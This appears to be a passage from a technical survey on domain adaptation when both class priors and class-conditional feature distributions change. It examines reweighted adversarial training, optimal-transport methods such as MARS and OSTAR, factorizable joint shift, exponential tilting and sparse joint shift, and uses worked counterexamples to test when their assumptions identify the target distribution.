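### Reweighted adversarial training

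If a representation satisfies generalized label shift, its target distribution must equal its source distribution after reweighting by the true class weights:

P_T(Z) = Σ_y w_y P_S(Z, Y=y)

This suggests changing adversarial training slightly so that it compares the target with the reweighted source. Li, Murias and colleagues had already combined an invariant representation with target class proportions estimated by matching distributions in *On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2019). With several sources, their method also gives more weight to those most similar to the target.

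The algorithm of Tachet des Combes and colleagues works as follows.

1. All class weights start at 1.
2. The discriminator learns to separate source from target representations, with each source example's loss multiplied by its class weight. The representation network learns to prevent this.
3. The classifier trains on the labelled source with a loss that gives every class equal total importance. This serves to keep the worst-class error low.
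4. During each pass through the data, the algorithm records the classifier's average predictions for each true source class and for the target as a whole.
5. At the end of the pass, it estimates new class weights from these records by the confusion-matrix method, constrained to be non-negative and to imply priors that sum to 1. It then averages them with the previous weights.

For fixed weights, the best discriminator outputs p_w(z) / (p_w(z) + p_T(z)), where p_w and p_T are the densities of the reweighted source and the target. Against this discriminator, the representation network in effect minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. Variants apply the same weights to a kernel discrepancy, or give the discriminator the classifier's predictions along with the representation.

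The algorithm adds little computation. For a dataset with 65 classes, it solves a quadratic programme with 65 unknowns about 100 times, while training takes tens of thousands of ordinary steps. In an experiment on digits that applied the weights to one loss at a time, weighting the discriminator's loss produced nearly all the improvement over the basic adversarial network.

The classifier's loss treats all classes equally, so it does not adapt the decision rule to the estimated target priors. This does little harm if the representation separates the classes well. Luo and Ren apply the estimated class weights to the classifier's loss too. This works better when classes overlap, provided the weights are right.

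### The conditions depend on unseen labels

Matching the reweighted source to the target is necessary for generalized label shift but not sufficient. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that it is sufficient under a clustering condition, where the representation space divides into one region per class and every member of a class lies in its own region in both domains. Only class y contributes to the distribution in its region, so if the overall distributions match there, the distributions of class y match too.

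Because the condition must hold in both domains, every target case must lie in the region of its own class. A classifier that predicts the class from the region would then already be perfect on the target. The condition therefore assumes successful adaptation, and checking it requires target labels.

Another theorem replaces perfect clusters with error rates. It bounds the largest total variation distance between a class's source and target representations by

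[ w_max ε_S + ε_T + √(8 D_JS) ] / γ

Here w_max is the largest class weight, D_JS compares the reweighted source with the target, and γ is the smallest target prior. The bound includes the unknown target error ε_T, and it can be too weak to help even when that error is low. Suppose there are two classes, and one has a prior of 0.5 in the source and 0.9 in the target. With a source error of 5%, a target error of 1% and D_JS = 0, the bound equals (1.8 × 0.05 + 0.01)/0.1 = 1, which every pair of distributions satisfies.

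When these conditions do not hold, the algorithm can get every target prediction wrong. Suppose a feature V is +1 for the ill and −1 for the healthy in the source, and the opposite in the target. Half of the source patients are ill, and so are 90% of the target patients. A classifier based on V makes no errors on the source, but it labels only 10% of target patients as ill, and all of its target labels are wrong. The confusion-matrix method then gives weights of 0.2 for the ill and 1.8 for the healthy, when the correct weights are 1.8 and 0.2. The algorithm cannot detect the failure, because the source error is zero and the wrong weights make the reweighted source match the target exactly.

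More training would not correct these weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the source error is zero and some set of weights makes the distributions match, the estimation step returns those weights. They note that the estimates are therefore stable but need not converge to the true weights. In their digit experiment, the estimates moved towards the true weights during training but did not reach them.

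*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls V a label-flipping feature because its correlation with a class has opposite signs in the two domains. A real example is the brightness of fluid on T1-weighted and T2-weighted brain scans. Wu, Chen and colleagues object that nobody knows how to identify the invariant components reliably with the algorithms proposed for generalized label shift. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* also names identifiability as the issue to resolve when both the priors and the class-conditional distributions change.

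### Using predictions in place of target labels

One response is to match the classes directly, using the model's own predictions (pseudo-labels) in place of the missing target labels. Luo and Ren's algorithm first trains on the source data alone, then alternates between estimating the class weights and reducing the kernel distance between each source class and the target cases the model assigns to it. In their comparison on images of office and household objects, matching within classes produced most of the improvement, and the class weights added about one more percentage point.

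Their theory supports the procedure's aim. If the true weights are used and Z has the same distribution within each class in both domains, the reweighted source and the target have the same joint distribution of Z and Y, so the same classifier is best for both. They also prove a converse, under a condition like the one on the Jensen-Shannon bound above. If Z still helps predict a case's domain once its class is known, P(Y|Z) must differ between the domains by at least a corresponding amount.

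These theorems concern the true target classes, but the algorithm matches the predicted ones. With the reversed feature, the model classifies every target patient with V = +1 as ill, and these patients match the ill source patients perfectly. The distance between source and target within each predicted class is therefore zero, so the procedure does not correct the error. Pseudo-labels are useful when the initial classifier is mostly right and matching can improve it.

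*Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) treats this dependence more openly. It studies models that count objects in images, where object density may differ between domains. Its theory describes the ideal case, where the target data are grouped correctly, and separately analyses the effect of the error rate in the pseudo-labels that define the groups.

*A Generalized Label Shift Perspective for Cross-Domain Gaze Estimation* (2025) applies the assumption to gaze direction, a continuous label. Matching each label value separately would require infinitely many comparisons, so the method compares kernel embeddings that cover the whole range of labels at once. The paper warns that poor pseudo-labels early in training may trap the model in a bad solution, and it adds a term that matches the overall distributions to make the pseudo-labels more reliable. Luo and Ren's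 result implies that, if the source is unweighted, this term conflicts with the matching within classes whenever the label distributions differ.

### Finding stable components with several sources

Wu and colleagues use several source domains to look for features that are stable within each class. Because all the sources have labels, the analyst can compare each class directly across them. They start from an existing method, the conditional invariant penalty, which minimizes the average source error plus a penalty on differences between sources in how the representation is distributed within each class. If V were reversed or just less reliable in one source hospital, a representation that used V would receive a larger penalty.

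The penalty alone does not use the target data. Wu and colleagues add a step that estimates the target priors from the stable representation and reweights the source examples to match. They prove that this approach finds the correct components for certain structural equation models in which the label causes the features. Any target error beyond that of the best classifier based on invariant components is then due only to finite samples.

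Analysts can also use stable components to detect failures in other methods. Suppose a feature U indicates the correct class for 90% of patients in each class, in every domain. A classifier based on U is then wrong for 10% of target patients. If it disagrees with a classifier based on V on 90% of target patients, the V classifier must be wrong for at least 80%. Analysts can count the disagreements without target labels, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the evidence that U is stable.

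The same comparison can guide training. Classifiers that use only invariant components are often not the most accurate, because requiring stability across several sources may exclude many useful features. Wu and colleagues therefore propose JointDIP, which matches the joint distribution of a learned representation and the stable components between source and target. The distribution of V alone can match perfectly, but the joint distribution of V and U cannot, because the two agree for 90% of source patients and only 10% of target patients. The paper proves, under structural equation models, that matching the joint distribution reduces the risk of learning label-flipping features.

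Even with several sources, a feature may not stay stable in the target, because the evidence of stability comes only from the sources. If V's association with the class has the same direction in every source hospital and reverses only in the target, the penalty does nothing to exclude V. Wu and colleagues argue that features which stay stable across varied sources are likely to stay stable in the target. Their argument is more convincing if the sources differ in the ways the target might. For example, data from ten hospitals that use the same scanner provide little evidence about which features will stay stable on a new scanner.

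*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* also learns from several sources but does not require any component to be stable within classes. It divides the learned representation into causes of the label, effects of the label, and other causes of those effects. To recover the target's joint distribution, it is enough to identify how the label depends on its causes and how the effects depend on the label and their other causes. Both relationships may change between domains. But under the approach's low-dimensional assumption, the target may differ from the sources only within the same limited family of changes.

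## Can source classes be moved onto target classes by the least-effort map?

An analyst can assume that the classes move as little as possible, instead of looking for features that stay stable within each class. Optimal transport makes this assumption precise. It treats a distribution as a pile of earth and finds the way to reshape one pile into another with the least total effort, where the effort of moving a grain is usually the squared distance it travels. A transport map φ sends each source point to one destination, so that the moved points have the target distribution. A transport plan can also divide the mass at one point among several destinations.

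The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into another. When the effort is measured by squared distance, it is the square root of the smallest average. For example, if a population is split evenly between 0 and 4 and must end up split evenly between 1 and 5, the least-effort plan moves everyone by 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. According to *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026), this distance is particularly useful for distributions that do not overlap, where several other measures are infinite or uninformative.

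If one feature follows N(m₀, σ₀²) in the source and N(m₁, σ₁²) in the target, the cheapest map is

φ(x) = m₁ + (σ₁/σ₀)(x − m₀)

This is a location-scale change with a positive multiplier. *Minkowski-Type Wasserstein Metrics and Barycenters for Location-Scale Mixtures* (Luo and Zhang, 2026) gives the version for several features, where a symmetric positive definite matrix replaces σ₁/σ₀. Such a matrix stretches or squeezes the data along perpendicular directions without rotating or reflecting the data.

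*Optimal transport meets speech* (2026), a tutorial review, describes the basic recipe for domain adaptation, which is to estimate a transport plan between the two feature distributions, move the labelled source examples accordingly, and train a classifier on the moved examples with their old labels. This can fail badly when the class priors change, because transport conserves mass. Suppose the source is 30% class A, at 0, and 70% class B, at 4, while the target is 90% A, at 1, and 10% B, at 5. The least-effort plan moves all of A and six-sevenths of B to 1. The B examples there outnumber the A examples two to one, so the classifier labels everything B and is wrong on 90% of target cases.

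### Matching whole classes

Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, match whole classes instead of individual points, so a class's size does not affect where it goes. Their method, MARS (Match And Reweight Strategy), estimates the target priors in three steps:

1. Divide the target features into as many components as there are classes, by fitting a mixture of normal distributions or by clustering, and record each component's share.
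2. Compute the distance from every source class to every target component, and find the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total.
3. Give each class the share of the component assigned to it.

In the example above, pairing A with the component at 1 and B with the one at 5 gives a total squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2, while the reverse pairing gives 25 + 9 = 34. MARS therefore correctly estimates the prior of A at 90%.

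The algorithm then uses the estimated priors to set the class weights for reweighted adversarial training, including the weights in the classifier's loss. A network called the critic replaces the discriminator and estimates the Wasserstein distance between the reweighted source representations and the target representations. The algorithm re-estimates the priors every 10 training iterations.

Rakotomamonjy and colleagues prefer this estimate to the confusion-matrix method, which assumes label shift. In their simulations with three normal classes, the confusion-matrix version worked well until the classes moved too far.

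MARS requires each target class to form a single component, which may not happen if a class has subtypes. Fitting a normal mixture is also difficult when there are many features or very rare classes. In one test with 100 features and three kinds of object, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues fitted a mixture, matched its components to classes, and labelled target images directly from it. This gave lower balanced accuracy (the share classified correctly in each class, averaged over classes) than an unadapted classifier in six of seven settings.

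### When the cheapest assignment is correct

The assignment is correct if the classes satisfy cyclical monotonicity. For every reordering σ of the classes,

Σ_j D(source class j, target class j) ≤ Σ_j D(source class j, target class σ(j))

where D is a distance between distributions. (If the two sides are equal for some σ, the assignment is ambiguous.) The table takes D to be the squared distance between class means and starts with A, B and C at 0, 4 and 8 in the source.

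| Target means of A, B, C | Cost of the correct assignment | Lowest cost of any other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | 3 | 35 | Correct |
| 5, 9, 13 | 75 | 107 | Correct |
| 5, 3, 9 | 27 | 11 | A and B swapped |

In the second row, A ends up next to B's old position and B next to C's. The assignment is still correct because all three classes moved together. In the third row, A has moved up past B, which barely moved, so swapping them takes less effort than matching them correctly. If the true target shares of A, B and C are 60%, 30% and 10%, MARS estimates them as 30%, 60% and 10%. A classifier based on this matching mislabels all of A and B, which is 90% of cases.

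Rakotomamonjy and colleagues give two conditions that each guarantee cyclical monotonicity. It holds if every source class is at least as close to its own target class as to any other. It also holds for normal classes with equal covariances if a single symmetric positive definite linear map takes all the source means to the target means, with D as in the table.

Rotations are riskier, especially with many classes. If k classes are evenly spaced around a circle and the whole circle turns, the least-effort map matches them correctly only when the rotation is less than 180/k degrees. A larger rotation can leave each class closer to a neighbour's old position than to its own. This limit is 60 degrees for three classes and 18 degrees for ten. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check cyclical monotonicity, since that would require target labels.

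### OSTAR: one map for all classes

Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping Conditional Distributions for Domain Adaptation Under Generalized Target Shift*, keep the target representations as they are and move the source representations onto them. They argue that forcing both domains into one invariant representation can blur the distinctions between target classes. Their method, OSTAR (Optimal Sample Transformation and Reweight), has four components:

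- a fixed encoder g, which turns the features X into a representation Z;
- a map φ from representations to representations, shared by all classes;
- estimated target priors p(y);
- a classifier f for the target domain.

The map is a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Moving the source examples with φ and reweighting them to the priors p(y) produces a new labelled population, N. Ideally, OSTAR would choose φ and p to solve

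minimize Σ_y E_S[ ‖φ(Z) − Z‖² | Y=y ], subject to P_N(Z) = P_T(Z)

The sum weights every class equally, however common it is. Because the priors can change, φ does not have to map surplus members of one class onto another.

In practice, the algorithm replaces the exact constraint with a penalty and minimizes

classification loss on N + λ · transport cost + Wasserstein distance between P_N(Z) and P_T(Z)

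Training proceeds as follows.

1. The encoder trains together with a source classifier, with the aim of reducing the source loss to zero. The encoder is then fixed, and all the priors start equal.
2. On each batch of data, the critic takes several steps to estimate the Wasserstein distance. The map then takes a step to reduce that distance and the transport cost, and the classifier takes a step on the moved, weighted source examples.
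3. Every two passes through the data, and later every five, the confusion-matrix method re-estimates the priors from the classifier's predictions on the moved source and the target. The algorithm averages the result with earlier estimates.

The confusion-matrix step is valid once φ has moved every source class onto the matching target class, because the moved source and the target then differ only by label shift. But an early error can become permanent, as in reweighted adversarial training. If the priors are wrong, φ can still make P_N(Z) match P_T(Z) by sending part of one class onto another, and the next estimate then gives the same wrong priors.

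Kirchmeyer and colleagues tested the transport penalty by adapting from MNIST to USPS digits with strongly imbalanced target classes. Balanced accuracy was 85.2% without the penalty and 88.6% with a penalty weight of λ = 0.01. With λ = 10,000 the map could hardly move anything, and accuracy was 86.9%, about the same as the unadapted classifier's 86.7%. The penalty therefore helped at λ = 0.01, although the differences were only one to three times the standard deviation across runs.

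### Four assumptions and a uniqueness result

The theory behind OSTAR rests on four assumptions:

1. **Source clusters.** Each source class occupies its own region of the representation space.
2. **Classes mapped whole.** The map that solves the transport problem sends each source class exactly onto one target class.
3. **Cyclical monotonicity.** The condition above holds, with the Wasserstein distance for squared costs as D.
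4. **Linear independence.** No target class-conditional distribution is a weighted combination of the others.

Proposition 1 of Kirchmeyer and colleagues says that under these assumptions the transport problem has exactly one solution, which moves every class to its counterpart and recovers the true target priors. Separate source clusters allow a single map to move each class independently. If the map keeps classes whole, the problem reduces to assigning source classes to target classes, and cyclical monotonicity makes the correct assignment the cheapest. The constraint then becomes

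Σ_y (p(y) − P_T(y)) P_T(Z|y) = 0

and linear independence forces every difference in priors to be zero.

The proposition's third assumption mistakenly sums distances, whereas the transport cost sums squared distances. Suppose A stays at (0, 0) and B moves from (5, 0) to (−3, 4). The correct assignment has a total distance of 8.9, compared with 10 for the swap, so the assumption holds as written. But the squared distances total 80 for the correct assignment and 50 for the swap, so the swap minimizes the transport cost.

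Assumption 2 is also much stronger than it looks. Suppose A and B form tight clusters at 0 and 4, both move up by 3, and the target is 70% A and 30% B. Effort here is the mean squared distance each class moves, summed over the classes, so the correct map takes 9 + 9 = 18. Setting the prior of B to 100% and sending 70% of it to 3 and 30% to 7 takes only 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4, because A then has a prior of zero and can stay where it is. Even if A must keep a tiny share of the target, the total is only about 12.4.

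The other three assumptions hold in this example, so only the second excludes the wrong answer. The correct solution takes the least effort only if the classes move by less than about 1.6, or 40% of the gap between them. MARS handles the larger move correctly because it requires a one-to-one assignment. OSTAR's algorithm takes its priors from the confusion matrix instead of choosing them to minimize effort, so it may avoid this error, but Proposition 1 does not guarantee it.

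### The bound on target error

Kirchmeyer and colleagues also bound the target error of the classifier f:

ε_T ≤ ε_N + (2M/p_min) · W₁( P_N(Z), P_T(Z) ) + 2M(1 + 1/p_min) · W₁( P_T(Z), Σ_y p(y) P_T(Z|y) )

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein distance for unsquared costs, M limits how quickly the classifier's output can change with Z, and p_min is the smallest estimated prior. Training directly reduces both the classifier's error ε_N on the moved source and the mismatch between the two feature distributions. The last term measures the effect of errors in the priors, and computing it would require target labels. The bound is loose with many classes. With 65 classes, p_min is at most 1/65, so the bound multiplies the mismatch by at least 130M.

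A step in the proof needs another assumption. It relies on a result of Rakotomamonjy and colleagues that treats each class distribution as a single indivisible point, so a perfect overall match implies that every class matches. But real classes can exchange members, so the overall distributions can match even when the classes don't. Suppose that after the move, A has scores of 0 or 1 and B has scores of 2 or 3, while in the target, A has scores of 0 or 2 and B has scores of 1 or 3, with all four scores equally common in both cases.

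Cyclical monotonicity holds here, the priors are right, and the overall distributions are identical. A classifier with its threshold between 1 and 2 makes no errors on the moved source, so the bound is zero, but the classifier gets half of the target cases wrong. The theorem would exclude this case if it required the least-effort map from N to the target to keep classes whole, but it has no such condition.

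### Are these assumptions milder than location-scale changes?

The least-effort approach and the 2013 location-scale approach each permit changes that the other excludes. Kirchmeyer and colleagues nevertheless describe their assumptions as milder than those of earlier papers with similar guarantees, including the 2013 paper, and Rakotomamonjy and colleagues call the 2013 assumption a particular case of theirs.

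Transport methods allow classes to change shape. In the earlier example where the ill group lost its severe cases, the only location-scale fit with positive multipliers gave a prevalence of 75%, when the true value was 30%. MARS would assign the target component at 4 to the ill, because their source mean was 5.6, and would estimate the prevalence correctly.

Location-scale changes, however, allow the classes to cross. If A is normally distributed and B is uniform, then under the 2013 theorem they can be identified by shape even after they have exchanged places. Cyclical monotonicity fails in that case, and a least-effort method swaps the labels. The 2013 method also gives each class its own offset, so the class means don't have to follow one shared linear map.

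OSTAR's linear-independence assumption is weaker than the 2013 condition because it concerns only the true target classes. But the 2013 condition also rules out other explanations of the target data. OSTAR relies on Assumptions 2 and 3 for that, and neither can be checked without target labels. A good fit is little evidence that they hold, because a flexible network can move the source onto almost any target distribution under almost any priors. A location-scale model is more rigid, so a bad fit can sometimes reveal a false assumption.

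### Rewarding confident and varied predictions

OSTAR's encoder learns from source labels alone, so it may not separate the target classes well, and moving the source points does not change that. Kirchmeyer and colleagues therefore add information maximization, which rewards confident and varied predictions and which *SPDIM* also uses for EEG recordings. The reward for confidence pushes the boundaries between classes into regions with few target cases. The reward for variety favors an average prediction spread evenly over the classes, which stops the classifier from confidently assigning every case to one class.

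The extended algorithm first applies these rewards to the classifier alone. It later updates the previously fixed encoder too, adding a loss that keeps the source classifier accurate.

The reward for an even spread penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the average prediction and the uniform distribution, which amounts to assuming that the target classes are equally common. If 90% of target cases belong to one of two classes, a perfect classifier has a penalty of 0.37. Moving another 10% of all cases into the rarer class would reduce the penalty to 0.19 but misclassify those cases. The reward for confidence does not prevent this, because wrong predictions can be just as confident as right ones.

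Most of the paper's tests suit this assumption, because for every dataset except the digits, Kirchmeyer and colleagues removed images only from the source, which left the target classes fairly balanced. In the MNIST-to-USPS test with the strongest imbalance, information maximization lowered balanced accuracy from 95.1% to 93.8% for the clustering version of MARS and from 94.6% to 91.7% for a confusion-matrix method. But it raised OSTAR's from 88.6% to 96.1%, so OSTAR led in this test only with the added step.

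An analyst could replace the uniform distribution with the estimated priors, but errors in those priors would then tend to reinforce themselves. The classifier would learn to predict classes at the wrong frequencies, and the next confusion-matrix estimate would reflect those frequencies.

### Newer transport methods

*Bi-level Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2025) addresses an extreme case of changing priors, in which some source classes do not occur in the target. It penalizes violations of mass conservation instead of forbidding them, so these classes can send very little mass to the target. The method learns one transport plan between individual examples and another between classes, and uses each to refine the other.

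In *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift*, Ren, Guo and Yan (2026) also cover target classes that the source lacks. They relax the conservation of mass and make the transport cost infinite between examples with different labels, using predicted labels for the target because it has no true ones. They identify examples from unshared classes by how much mass each one exchanges with the other domain. They assume only that, within a local neighbourhood, shared classes are closer to each other than to unshared classes, because the variation within one shared class can exceed the gap between an unshared class and another shared one.

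Luo and Zhang reduce computation by transporting the components of a mixture instead of individual examples. The running time then grows linearly with the number of examples, whereas matching individual points takes at least quadratic time. On VisDA-C, a benchmark for adapting from computer-generated to real images, they report accuracy competitive with existing transport methods, with much less computation. Their method still conserves total mass, so it does not by itself correct for changed class priors.

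Faster computation does not reduce the amount of data required. *The Fundamental Limits of Valid Transport Map Estimation* (2026) proves that estimating any valid transport map, not just the least-effort one, is at least as hard as estimating the target distribution in Wasserstein distance. Without smoothness or other structure, the error falls only as n^(−1/d) with n cases and d features when d is large. With 100 features, halving the error would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many cases. Classification can succeed with a much less accurate map, since the moved examples only have to put the decision boundary in roughly the right place.

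## Which other assumptions identify the target distribution?

Location-scale changes, stable representations and least-effort maps all restrict how the features of a class may differ between domains. An analyst can instead restrict the density ratio

P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y)

which is the weight of a source example in the reweighting corrections. It depends on x alone under covariate shift and on y alone under label shift. Under generalized target shift it depends on both, and the assumptions differ in how they let x and y combine.

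### A function of x times a function of y

Factorizable joint shift is the assumption that

P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y) = h(x) g(y)

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* shows that every shift of this form amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, an epidemic might raise the prevalence of a disease, and doctors might then refer more of the patients who show a certain sign.

With two classes, the odds of illness must change by the same factor, g(ill)/g(healthy), at every value of x. For a yes-or-no sign, this means the odds ratio between sign and disease stays the same. The old device finds the sign in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, so its odds ratio is (0.8/0.2)/(0.2/0.8) = 16. A device with rates of 90% and 36% would have the same odds ratio. The new device in the hospital example has rates of 90% and 40% and an odds ratio of 13.5, so the assumption is false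 there, though not by much.

Unlabelled data do not determine the factor. If half of the target patients show the sign, factors of 1, 9 and 36 imply prevalences of 17%, 50% and 72% respectively, and all three reproduce the target features exactly.

An outside estimate of the prevalence identifies the target distribution, because with two overlapping classes only one factor is compatible with that estimate. Suppose health statistics show that 30% of the target hospital's patients are ill, and 55% of them have the sign. The factor is then about 2.2, and the estimated probability of illness given the sign is 0.50. The true value is 0.49, while the label-shift correction gave 0.85.

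Without such a figure, the analyst can add a constraint:

E_S[h(X) | Y=y] = 1 for every class y

Then g(y) is the class weight, and h(x) is the common density ratio discussed earlier as an alternative to location-scale changes. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* shows that the maximum-likelihood method for label shift also solves this problem if the method converges and an exact fit exists.

The constrained model can fit targets that label shift cannot. In the earlier example, where a scan shows no sign, a faint sign or a clear sign, label shift always gives a faint sign in 30% of patients. A target with 40% fits the constrained model if faint signs have become a third more common in both groups and the other results a seventh less common. Because h(x) multiplies the probability of every class at x equally, it cancels out of P_T(Y|x), so the analyst's predictions are the same as under label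 shift with the same class weights. The label-shift correction is therefore valid for more targets than the label-shift assumption covers.

This assumption still cannot fit every target distribution. With a yes-or-no clinical sign, the constraint forces h to equal 1, so the assumption cannot fit a hospital where 90% of patients show the sign.

Generalized label shift also implies the constrained model if, in both domains, the stable representation Z keeps everything in X that helps predict the label. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* suggests that an analyst might then skip the search for Z and apply maximum likelihood to the original features.

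The example with a stable blood test and a new device shows why that proviso matters. The blood test satisfies generalized label shift, but the sign adds information that the blood test lacks. Applying maximum likelihood to both results gives an estimated prevalence of 44%, although the true value is 30% and the constrained model fits the target perfectly.

The target distribution is also harder to identify when the label is continuous and the features take few values. The paper gives an example with a normally distributed label and a two-valued feature, whose first value rises from 16% of source cases to 40% of target cases. From three different starting points, the algorithm matched the 40% almost exactly but produced three clearly different label distributions, because one proportion is not enough to determine a continuous distribution.

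### Tilting each class separately

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*, allow each class its own change, as long as the logarithm of the ratio is linear:

log [ P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y) ] = θ_y · T(x) + α_y

Here T(x) is a list of statistics that the analyst chooses, while the slopes θ_y and constants α_y are unknown. Setting all the slopes to zero gives label shift. Giving every class the same slopes produces a factorizable joint shift.

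Moving the mean of a normal distribution is a tilt with T(x) = x. If a class moves from N(m, 1) to N(m + b, 1), the log ratio of its densities is

−(x − m − b)²/2 + (x − m)²/2 = b x − b m − b²/2

The slope is the distance moved. A change in the class prior only adds to the constant, and including x² in T(x) allows the variance to change too. Tilting therefore covers every location-scale change for normal classes with one feature, but not for other shapes. For example, tilting cannot move a uniform distribution from the interval between 0 and 1 to the interval between 0.5 and 1.5, because the source has no values above 1 to reweight.

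Even when classes are normally distributed, reweighting greatly reduces the effective sample size if a class moves far. When a class moves by b standard deviations, n reweighted source examples are equivalent to about n e^(−b²) unweighted ones. For 10,000 examples, that is about 3,700 after a move of one standard deviation and about one after a move of three.

Maity and colleagues use the normal case to show that the tilt is not identifiable in general. Tilting can turn any normal class into any other with the same covariance, so the class labels can be swapped, as they could under the location-scale assumption.

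They restore uniqueness with anchor sets. An anchor set for class k is a region where source examples of class k occur and examples of other classes never do. A tilt cannot introduce a class where the source has none, so within this region

log [ P_T(x) / P_S(x) ] = θ_k · T(x) + α_k

Both densities on the left are observable. With one statistic, two points with different values of T(x) determine the line. With more statistics, T(x) must vary more within the anchor set. If every class has such a set, only one set of slopes and constants can fit. This condition is much weaker than requiring the classes to be separate everywhere, because they may overlap outside their anchor sets.

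Fitting the model requires a source classifier but no density estimates. If η_k(x) is the classifier's probability for class k, the method chooses the slopes and constants to maximize

average over target of log Σ_k η_k(x) exp(θ_k · T(x) + α_k) − log [average over source of exp(θ_y · T(x) + α_y)]

The resulting weights can serve to retrain the model or to estimate its accuracy on the target.

Whether the assumption holds depends on the choice of T. In the earlier example, where the ill group lost its severe cases, a statistic that marks scores above 6 would let the model reduce the share of those cases to almost nothing. With T(x) = x alone, the tilt would also shift the mild cases towards lower scores, so the assumption would be false. Maity and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases like this, where the same subgroups occur in both domains with different frequencies. They suggest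 using the output of a pre-trained neural network as T when the subgroups are not known in advance.

### Only a few features change

An analyst may have good reason to think that most features are stable within each class without knowing which ones. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, turn this into an assumption called sparse joint shift. For some set I of at most m features,

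P_S(x_rest | x_I, y) = P_T(x_rest | x_I, y)

The density ratio then depends only on the label and the features in I. When m = 0, this is label shift. The paper's example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Over two years, departures rise in some American states and fall in others, but within each state, the other features of customers who leave have the same distribution as before, as do those of customers who stay.

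The hospital with the new device and the stable blood test satisfies this assumption with m = 1, since only the sign has changed. But the assumption doesn't identify the prevalence, because a change in the blood test alone fits the data equally well and implies 58% instead of 30%.

A third result shows which explanation is correct. Suppose 60% of the ill and 30% of the healthy have a fever, independently of the other two results within each class. If the prevalence were 58%, 47.5% of target patients would have a fever, but only 39% do, so the blood test cannot be the only result that changed within the classes. Fever cannot be the only one either, because the sign and the blood test would still imply different prevalences. The remaining explanation, that only the sign changed, is the correct one.

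Chen and colleagues prove the general version. The true explanation and a rival could each involve m features, so the theorem conditions on both groups. At every fixed value of those features, the source distributions of the remaining features must be linearly independent across classes. Since the two groups could cover 2m features, fewer than half of the features may change.

Tabular data such as customer records might satisfy this assumption, but images usually will not, because a new scanner alters every pixel. An analyst could apply the assumption to a learned representation instead, but a new scanner may change many of its coordinates too.

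Their algorithm, SEES, searches for weights that depend on few features and make the reweighted source resemble the target. It then uses the weights to estimate how a model's accuracy has changed, and returns the selected features as an explanation. On real datasets with natural shifts, Chen and colleagues report that its error in estimating performance was, in the best case, 66% lower than that of standard approaches.

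### Building target classes from several sources

With several labelled sources, the analyst can also learn from the data how each class varies between places.

Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf (2015), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, assume that every target class is a weighted combination of the same class in the n sources:

P_T(x|y) = Σ_i α_iy P_i(x|y), where Σ_i α_iy = 1

The weights can differ between classes and can be negative, provided the result is a proper distribution. To rule out confusion between classes, Zhang and colleagues require that if we form one linear combination of the source distributions for each class, the nonzero combinations are always linearly independent. Any candidate that reproduces P_T(X) then has the correct class priors and class-conditional distributions, even if the sources are redundant within a class and the weights are therefore not unique.

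In the case of the missing severe patients, suppose 60% of the ill at one source hospital have the mild form and 40% the severe form, while at a second the figures are 90% and 10%. Weighting the two sources by −1/3 and 4/3, respectively, removes the severe cases exactly, since −0.4/3 + 4 × 0.1/3 = 0. If healthy patients' scores follow N(0, 1) everywhere, the target data then give the correct prevalence of 30%, whereas the location-scale fit gave 75%.

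Mixing sources keeps their separate positions rather than averaging them. If ill patients have an average score of 4 at one hospital and 6 at another, an equal mixture contains two groups, centred on 4 and 6, not one group centred on 5. The mixture assumption is therefore false for a target device that gives intermediate readings, although it may be a fair approximation when the differences are small.

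Estimation is simpler than under the location-scale assumption. The unknowns are the products β_iy = P_T(y) α_iy, and the kernel distance to the target is a convex quadratic function of them, so quadratic programming finds the minimum without searching over location-scale transformations. Summing β_iy over the sources i gives the target class prior P_T(y).

To judge how many sources are needed, Zhang and colleagues compute the rank of the matrix of inner products between a class's kernel embeddings in the different sources. In a simulation that built each class from three normal distributions, the rank stayed at 3 when they added a fourth and fifth source. If the rank keeps rising with every new source, the target probably also contains something the existing sources lack.

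On product reviews with four classes, combining the source classifiers with the estimated weights reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for a single classifier trained on all the sources. But the reviews in each target sample came from the same four product categories as the sources, so the mixture assumption was approximately true by design. On four collections of object photographs, the method was best on two and averaged 55.1%, compared with 50.5% for the single classifier.

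### Treating the changes as latent variables

In their 2020 work on graphical models, Zhang and colleagues treat each domain as a random draw from a population of domains. A graph connects the label and the features, and an unobserved variable θ governs each mechanism that can change. These variables are independent of one another and constant within a domain. Prediction averages over the values that the unlabelled target features leave plausible:

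P(y | x, target features) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | target features) dθ

The analyst does not have to know which mechanisms change, because the method detects them by adding the domain index to the graph as a variable. If a feature still depends on the index no matter which other variables the analysis conditions on, its mechanism must differ between domains. Neural networks then learn how each changing mechanism varies with its θ. Only the mechanisms that produce the label and its direct effects need adapting.

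Zhang and colleagues argue that a prior on θ can give "soft" identifiability when the target distribution is not strictly identifiable. In their example, the label Y is normal with variance θ_Y, and X equals Y plus noise with variance θ_X. The target data determine only the sum θ_Y + θ_X. Gamma priors on the two variances make some ways of dividing the sum more plausible than others, so the analyst still learns something about θ_Y.

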